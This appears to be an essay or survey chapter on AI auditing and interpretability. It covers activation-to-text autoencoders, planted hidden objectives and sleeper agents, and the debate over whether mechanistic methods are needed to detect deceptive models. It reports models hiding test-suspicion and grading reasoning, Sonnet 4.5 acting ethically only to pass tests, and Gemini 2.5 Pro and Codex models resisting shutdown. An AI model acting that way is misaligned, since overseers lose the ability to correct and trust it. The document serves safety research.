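The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

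$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(h).$$

The idea is that if $R$ can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain the activation's information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as $1-\mathcal L/\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$. This is 0 if $R$ always guesses the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 if it copies the activation perfectly. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

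Nothing in $\mathcal L$ requires the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To keep the text in English, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote. This step alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalise large departures from the style of those summaries.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break included a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations with $R$, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The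 intervention worked about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers then returned to the model from the 2025 contest. Agents that could read these descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without the training data. In the original contest, the only team without that data had failed. This is probably the best evidence so far that white-box access can substitute for access to the training data. But the model had learned about reward models from documents that described them explicitly, which may have made that knowledge unusually easy to put into words.

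### Evidence from released models

Anthropic used the same method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Changing the prompt's mention of vodka to champagne made no difference. The descriptions showed the same pattern in four other conversations, each involving a different language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

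Like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, this was a flaw nobody had planted. Here a white-box method did help find the cause, but the symptom, an answer in Russian, was already obvious.

According to the descriptions, Opus 4.6 also sometimes appeared to suspect that it was being tested without mentioning this in its answer or its written reasoning. Nobody can check this against what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements varied as expected. The suspicion showed up more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when they rewrote a test to be more realistic. AI Beat (2026) reports rates of 16–26% in test samples and under 1% in real conversations.

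The figures measure the model's suspicion that it is being tested, not its behaviour, so they don't establish AI Beat's claim that the model behaves differently when it suspects scrutiny. A model may recognise a test and act as it would have anyway. The figures do weaken an assumption behind Hubinger's calculation about clean tests, that the model treats tests and real use alike. For this model, that now has to be established case by case.

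In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the same method revealed reasoning about how a task would be graded, in training transcripts where the model wrote nothing about grading. This is closer to concealment, although a model can leave a thought out without trying to hide it. OpenAI had concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that auditors can't rely solely on what a model writes, and the cases from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show why.

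In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described where such unspoken reasoning may happen: a small, changing set of internal representations they call the J-space. These representations are in effect unspoken words for the concepts the model is reasoning with at that moment. According to Anthropic's summary, they causally affect how well the model does on reasoning tasks. For instance, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still talked normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

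If planning a deception takes that kind of reasoning, an auditor has much less to monitor. But Anthropic also reports that most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. If a model prepared harmless-looking habits in advance, as some of Nanda's discussion group feared, reading the J-space might reveal the preparation but could easily miss the habits themselves.

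### Whether the descriptions are true

Anthropic's announcement of the text method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The text contains many false claims. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims doesn't fall as training continues.

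The training objective may explain this. $R$ relies on whatever distinguishes one activation from others, so a wrong detail on the right theme does little harm to its reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the idea on 40 conversations. For each one, a monitoring model compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations, and the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account won only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

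An auditor wants to know whether a particular claim is true, for example that the model knew its answer was wrong. She seldom needs to know which conversation an activation came from. If she starts out undecided and uses a test that is right 60% of the time, she ends up 60% sure. That may be enough to justify looking further, but hardly enough to hold back a release.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around three auditing tasks: bringing out knowledge the model hasn't stated, telling whether a hint misled it, and detecting when it makes something up without saying so. Performance on all the tests improved early in training, but extended training made it worse on some of them. A developer who keeps training because the reconstructions are still improving could therefore end up with a poorer auditing tool. Letting the autoencoder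 draw on several layers and positions at once gave better results and fewer false claims.

Computation is less of an obstacle. Describing every token of a long conversation takes a lot of it, but Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an auditor can skip most tokens. They worked with 4.7 million descriptions from conversations involving concealment or prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model reads), and counted a success whenever at least one description was about the threat. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the positions kept nearly all of the successes, and the structure of the chat was usually a better guide to which 5% than signals from inside the model. This measure doesn't show how often descriptions mention threats that aren't there.

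### What a planted flaw can prove

The table lists hit rates and false alarms by the kind of access each method needs. Rates in different rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ so much in difficulty.

| Study | Access | Hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues, prefilling | Black-box | Over 90% on two secrets of three | Not measured; the auditor always had to guess |
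| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% | Not measured; any of ten guesses counted |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Black-box | 58.0% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools | White-box | 46.9% on the easiest models; below ordinary chat on models with the stronger training against confession | Not measured; honesty steering drew false confessions |
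| Anthropic, probe on a sleeper agent | White-box | AUC of 99.3% | Depend on the threshold |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents reading descriptions | White-box | Higher than with other tools, even without training data | Some claims in the descriptions are false |
| Anthropic, human teams in 2025 | Varied; three teams had training data | 3 of 3 teams with the data, 0 of 1 without | No innocent model included |
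| Anthropic's auditing agents, 2025 | White-box and training data | 13% alone, 42% pooled | No innocent model included |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Anthropic's usual pre-release methods | 3 of 3 overt saboteurs | 0 of 2 innocent models |

All of these hit rates concern flaws that somebody planted. They estimate the first of the two quantities below, whereas an auditor with a new model needs the second:

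$$P(\text{found}\mid\text{planted flaw}),\qquad P(\text{found}\mid\text{flaw that arose unplanned}).$$

A high value of the first shows that the method can find something, but finding nothing doesn't show that a model is sound, because the second could be much lower. The arithmetic is the same as for a dictionary search that finds nothing. If an auditor starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a hidden objective, and her method finds 58% of such objectives without false alarms, finding nothing lowers her estimate to 4.5%. With a hit rate of 22%, it falls only to 8%. Those hit rates are roughly the best overall rate in *AuditBench* and the average on its hardest models, so even among planted flaws the answer depends heavily on how they were planted.

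Several findings suggest that unplanned flaws would be harder to find than planted ones. The sleeper agents' signal was suspiciously strong, and Cywiński and colleagues found that an advantage of white-box methods faded when they made their training data less artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model. An objective that emerged over months of training might be spread much more widely. In one respect, though, unplanned flaws might be easier to find, because researchers train their test models hard not to confess, and a model with an unplanned flaw might have had no such training. The model with the reward-model objective readily admitted its aim until its developers trained it not to. *AuditBench* shows that training against disclosure makes models harder to audit.

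One way round the problem is to study behaviour that nobody planted but whose causes can be tested by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected loan applicant the same kind of evidence. The results of these experiments provide correct answers against which predictions can be checked. The researchers then asked AI agents to predict each experiment's result. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

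That result is discouraging for white-box methods, and it comes from more natural behaviour than most of the others. But its scope is limited. Knowing which words in a prompt trigger a behaviour is different from knowing the model's objective, and a transcript is probably a better guide when the model isn't concealing anything.

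## The dispute over whether safety assurance needs mechanistic methods, 2023 to 2026

Auditors have practised mostly on models whose flaws somebody planted, and none of those models was an especially good deceiver. The argument that safety assurance needs mechanistic methods is about models that would be. It goes like this:

1. A capable deceptive model can give the same outputs as an honest one on every test that people are able to run.
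2. The results of those tests then can't tell an auditor which of the two she has.
3. The two models would act differently somewhere outside the tests, so something inside them must differ.
4. An auditor who wants assurance therefore has to examine the internals.
5. To pick out the difference that matters, she has to understand how the internals produce behaviour, which takes mechanistic methods.

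Each step of the argument has had defenders. Christiano imagined a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving, and so would pass every feasible test. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, writes that ordinary machine learning can measure a model's output, while what the model thinks internally is the special domain of interpretability researchers. Christiano also argued that the machinery for calculated misbehaviour must already be running on ordinary inputs, where an inspector might find it. As for understanding, the *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, holds that deeper mechanistic verification is necessary because models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable.

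Part of the argument is simple mathematics. Let $f_H$ be the honest model and $f_D$ the deceptive one, with the same architecture, and let $T$ be the inputs that testers can produce. Then

$$f_D(x)=f_H(x)\ \text{for every }x\in T,\qquad f_D(x')\neq f_H(x')\ \text{for some }x'\notin T.$$

With identical parameters the two would be the same function, so their parameters must differ. But two honest models trained from different random starting weights have different parameters too. What an auditor needs is some internal measurement $z$ that is more likely in one kind of model than in the other, because $z$ changes her odds by

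$$\frac{P(D\mid z)}{P(H\mid z)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(z\mid D)}{P(z\mid H)}.$$

For test outputs the last ratio is exactly 1, as it was for Christiano's model. Nothing guarantees that she can compute a $z$ for which the ratio is far from 1, and the theorem on undetectable backdoors describes models for which she can't. She also has to know roughly what the ratio is to interpret her measurement. Much of the dispute since 2023 has been about whether real models are this good at deceiving, and whether anyone can find a suitable $z$.

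### Segerie's case against relying on interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went through Nanda's list of reasons for doing interpretability and rejected most of them. He thought people could probably do whatever they wanted to do with interpretability better without it. His criticism covered large models like GPT but not small ones. He expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a large model, ordinary prompting would have played a large part in the discovery.

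Segerie doubted that the first dangerous models would be able to hide their plans. A language model produces each token in a single pass through its layers, and he didn't believe that a network could work out how to take over the world in one pass. He thought it would have to write out its reasoning, which people can read more easily than activations. The researcher Fabien Roger, who had described this possibility, gave it a 20% chance. Segerie put it at about 60%. To avoid building a model that could hide its plans, he wanted developers to make this outcome likelier, for example by training models to reason only in understandable English.

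Events have partly supported his view. Models now write long chains of reasoning, and investigators learn a lot from them. But investigators using white-box methods on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview also found thoughts about tests and grading that did not appear in what the models wrote.

Segerie also argued that examining the internals might not help. He quotes Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception while someone inspects it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so. It might behave well because good behaviour works while someone is watching. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, because the parts that will later plan the misbehaviour may indeed be running already, but as general planning ability, which an honest model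 would also have.

*Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes how, as a model's thinking becomes more general, useful reasoning steps can combine into deception even though no single step looks deceptive. Segerie adds that some of a system's thinking can happen outside the network. If a model's policy is to look up a recipe book and do what it finds there, inspecting its weights won't show what it will do.

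All of this is consistent with the claim that the two models' parameters differ, but makes it less likely that the difference is in one place where an inspector would recognise it.

Segerie also objected that 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme in June 2023 were about interpretability, which he thought far too many when governance and other technical problems were short of people. He warned that understanding models also helps developers build stronger ones, and said that knowledge of induction heads had already led to better architectures. These are reasons to do less interpretability research, but they would do little to persuade someone who expected to face a model that hides its reasoning. Segerie himself wanted some researchers to continue the work.

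### From access to explanation

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much more efficient than guessing. This supports giving auditors access to a model's internals rather than only its outputs, but neither gradient search nor fine-tuning requires an explanation of how the model works.

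According to Segerie, Stephen Casper criticised mechanistic research for cherry-picking its results, working on toy problems and failing to produce anything useful, and urged researchers to judge all types of solution by the same standard. Segerie illustrates the point with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which presented a way to generate text strings that get past models' safeguards. The method uses gradients but involves no interpretation. Segerie suspects that people in AI safety would have been very excited if mechanistic researchers had achieved the same result by studying a model's internals.

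The best reason to think that an auditor must understand a model's internals, and not just use them, is that she may otherwise be unable to check her tools. A probe can work without explaining anything, but somebody has to train it on labelled examples and then measure how often it is right. *Gerard Boxo's Shortform* describes probes as a reasonable choice for detecting jailbreaks, because a person can read the text and see whether the probe got it right. With internal deception, the text may not settle the matter. If a deceptive model produces the same outputs as an honest one, nobody can label the examples by reading them.

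Researchers get round this by training models to deceive, so that the researchers know the right answer. But the outputs of such models can differ in length, style or language, and Boxo warns that it is hard to separate these differences from real signs of the behaviour. A probe might detect the effects of the training rather than the deception itself. An auditor who knew what a component computes, and how later layers use the result, would depend less on labelled examples.

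She could also run an experiment that requires access to the model's internals. If she found the part of Christiano's model that checks for the factors of RSA-2048, she could overwrite the result of the check with "yes", even though she couldn't produce the factors. The model's outputs would then reveal the behavior that the check triggers.

Nobody has done this with a naturally deceptive model. Boxo thinks that progress could come from better behavioural evaluation as well as from mechanistic methods. He also thinks that mechanistic work in an audit has to produce behavioural evidence, and he doubts that it can do this better than simpler techniques.

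Bau gives another reason for wanting an explanation. He questions whether a hidden objective or a censored topic amounts to lying. Showing that a model is deceiving someone would require understanding it well enough to trace an intention to create a false belief, for example through how it reasons about what other people know. But a developer deciding whether to release a model may not need to settle whether its behaviour counts as a lie.

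### An isolated demand for rigour

By 2025 Nanda was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says he no longer regards interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He argues that people who still hold that view make an isolated demand for rigour, applying a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability. He accepts their point that a deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but says they assume interpretability has no problems of comparable depth.

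Nanda thinks interpretability has several limitations. The tools miss things, and researchers rarely have a ground truth to check them against. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of messy, half-learned rules. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he isn't sure. A clever model might also learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools can't read them. And to show that a model contains no deception, an auditor would have to know how much of the model she must understand, such as whether 99% is enough or 99.99% is needed.

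One reader replied that an auditor who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, which would remove anything hidden in the other 0.1%. This works only if the understood part is still useful by itself. GPT-4 became much weaker when it ran on a dictionary's reconstruction of its activations, and having a dictionary falls far short of understanding every entry in it.

The charge of unfairness is not entirely justified. Against an ideal deceiver, more output tests would never change the auditor's odds, while better tools for reading internals might, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. But Nanda does show that needing a method is no evidence that it will be good enough. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to reach that level for systems far more intelligent than people without a breakthrough.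 He isn't very confident of this, partly because AI systems may end up doing the research.

He also corrected his own post, which argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. On rereading Amodei's essay, he found that Amodei doesn't quite make that claim. The view that interpretability is strictly necessary seems to have had fewer public defenders than the dispute over it would suggest.

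Nanda proposes instead to combine imperfect methods that make different mistakes. A white-box method is still worth having if it catches some deceptive models that behavioural tests miss, even if it misses more overall. He also thinks testers have more black-box tricks than people assume. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or they can question many copies that can't coordinate and check their answers for inconsistencies. Each trick makes it harder for a deceptive model to match an honest one on every test.

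Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised how his view of the field had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, disappointed with its own and others' progress, it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they use the model's internals. One of the paper's examples is closer to the situation in the necessity argument than any planted flaw is.

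When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers built a direction in the activations, $v$, from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much as in the sleeper-agent work. They then used it as a steering vector, subtracting it from the activations instead of scoring prompts with it:

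$$h'(x)=h(x)-\alpha v.$$

Changing the model along this direction, with strength $\alpha$, made it less likely to treat its situation as a test. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions found with sparse autoencoders worked no better, despite years of effort on the technique.

In this case the model's outputs alone were no longer informative, and a white-box method recovered some of the information. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and after altering its activations they went back to judging it by its behaviour. The DeepMind team notes that the vector may have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal, though the team doesn't think this happened. Sonnet 4.5 was also not an ideal deceiver, because it sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

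DeepMind's team didn't need access to the model's internals to explain a second case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, warned that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's chain of thought and found that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clear instruction. DeepMind couldn't investigate those models because their weights are closed.

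The team sorts methods by whether they use a model's internals and whether their goal is explanation. It calls anything about internals "mechanistic", which is much looser than the narrow definition.

| | Aims to explain behaviour | Has some other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Searching activations for a hidden goal | Steering Sonnet 4.5; probes that watch for misuse |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Reading the chain of thought; prefilling an answer | Ordinary training and benchmarks |

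The Sonnet 4.5 result belongs in the top right-hand cell, so using a model's internals without explaining them has succeeded on at least one serious concealment problem. The team has also dropped its earlier belief that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous. For instance, its prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false.

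All of this evidence comes from models that don't conceal much. The team acknowledges that a lie detector could do perfectly on today's examples by catching explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", and then fail against strategic deception. One commenter on the post raised the same worry about prefilling, which works now because models don't check for it. The commenter proposed teaching a test model about prefilling first, then seeing whether white-box methods do better than prefilling. This would test the necessity argument more fairly than most of the tests in the 2025 and 2026 audits.

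### Replies from the ambitious side

Four days after the announcement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the older aim of full understanding. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out values. Each printed value gives a few bits of information and often misleads, while a debugger shows all at once which assumptions were wrong. He thinks full understanding would help most when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, as when the model may be scheming. He claims that it would make the question much easier to answer, not that it is the only way to answer it.

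He also argues that a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell whether it will still work on a very different model. In the same way, an engineer who gets broken software to work by toggling settings doesn't know when it will break again. The pragmatic approach collects evidence from current models, and that evidence can't easily settle the question.

Gao reports progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model, GPT-2, picks "Mary" over "John" when a sentence calls for the other person's name. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is a little unfair because these circuits come from new models that the team trained to be sparse. To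 check a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour survives. Gao also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that anyone can think of, and that full understanding might be impossible.

A commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail in a large model. The commenter argued that a person might still try to answer one question at a time, but to be certain of any answer she would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong, which again requires all the detail. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more robust than today's, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. Another commenter replied that the simpler methods are limited because developers who select models by what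 a tool shows encourage models that the tool can't read, and that a better understanding might remain reliable for longer.

The Alignment Research Center has offered both sides a set of small models to practise on, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest model its researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they have not fully understood the next one, which has 432. *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given in August (Hilton, 2026), proposes matching random sampling in estimating a model's average error as an intermediate goal, applying an aim the center already had. The goal is precise, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can say what full understanding is. Full understanding is still far off, since the models that auditors examine have billions of parameters.

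A third position is that another AI system should do the work of understanding the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) recommends training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only that list. With enough data, the assistant should understand the model better than any person could. But the assistant learns from behaviour the model has shown, so it gets little practice at predicting misbehaviour if the model has never misbehaved in the training data and no intervention has made it do so.

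In 2026, Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. He thinks those who try to do both take on slow white-box work and then have it judged by short-term results. One of his examples is the method that turns activations into text, which can invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. His criticism is mostly about how to organise research. The Sonnet 4.5 case counts against a strict choice between understanding and metrics, because the steering began when researchers wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use.

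Bau disagreed with the pragmatic turn for other reasons. He counts lie detection as only one of three purposes of interpretability, and thinks it more important that the field help people keep understanding the world as AI systems take over more of the thinking. He also defends research driven by curiosity about what thinking is. In his view, the field would be worth having even if safety assurance turned out not to need it.

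### When a company does the concealing

The newer goals came from people worried about very capable AI, but the argument that safety assurance needs mechanistic methods doesn't depend on who wants the explanation. The Oxford agenda calls for mechanistic verification, and its intended user is a family doctor using an AI system to help with a diagnosis. A lender or insurer that hides discrimination poses much the same problem as a model with a hidden aim.

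Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes research on models that set insurance prices. Insurers often explain such models with partial dependence plots. To show the effect of age, the plot puts each age $a$ into every customer's record in turn and averages the resulting prices:

$$PD(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(a,z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is everything else in customer $i$'s record. The averages include people who hardly exist, such as a young driver with decades of experience. An insurer can alter the prices for those imaginary people until the plot looks neutral, and leave real customers' prices almost unchanged.

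Here is an invented case with three equally common kinds of customer.

| Age | Years of driving | Price | Real customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | $1,200 | Yes |
| 65 | 5 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 65 | 45 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 25 | 45 | $600 | No |

The plot shows an average of $1,000 at age 65 and $(1{,}200+1{,}200+600)/3=1{,}000$ at age 25. The line is flat, although young drivers pay $200 more than older ones with the same experience.

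A regulator could expose this insurer by requesting two quotes, one for a 25-year-old and one for a 65-year-old, who have each driven for five years. The concealment therefore defeats one explanation method but not black-box testing. If the insurer's system recognised the regulator's queries and priced them fairly, however, tests could no longer distinguish it from an honest system. The two systems would still have to differ internally, so the regulator would have a reason to demand the weights. Every step of the necessity argument therefore applies to protecting an ordinary customer.

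A regulator might want to be sure that the insurer's system never charges anyone more for being young, whatever the rest of their record. That is a claim about all inputs, which testing couldn't establish even if the insurer were honest. It seems that concealment and claims about every input create the demand for examining a system's internals, and that both can arise under the older goals of user trust and fair decisions.

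The regulator has options that an auditor of a deceptive model may lack. She can collect the prices that real customers paid, much as ProPublica compared defendants' scores with what they went on to do. An insurer profits from discrimination only by charging many people, which leaves plenty of evidence, whereas a model that misbehaves once, with irreversible results, leaves none until the harm is done. The regulator can also order the insurer to hand over its emails or to use a model simple enough to read, but nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do what a frontier model does.

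The philosopher Carlos Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021) that the right explanation depends on who is asking and what they need to do. A person affected by a decision usually wants to know why the system made it, which calls for an account of what the system responded to. A developer repairing the system needs to know how it works and where in it a given step takes place. This fits the history, since the call for mechanistic methods grew as developers and auditors replaced doctors and defendants as the people asking. The insurance example suggests, though, that the asker's role isn't enough to determine which explanation is needed. A customer who trusts the insurer needs only to know which facts raised her price, but once she suspects that the explanation is rigged, somebody has to check it against the system itself.

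Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and that they can often achieve those ends without it. In her view, treating opacity as the problem makes people overlook solutions that involve no interpretation. Segerie and the DeepMind team later reached similar conclusions about safety, apparently without drawing on her work.

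Her point also shows that the necessity argument assumes assurance has to come from knowing what the model is like. If the aim is to prevent harm, sandboxes and monitors like OpenAI's might achieve it without anyone finding out whether the model is deceptive. Mechanistic methods would then be unnecessary for as long as the containment holds.
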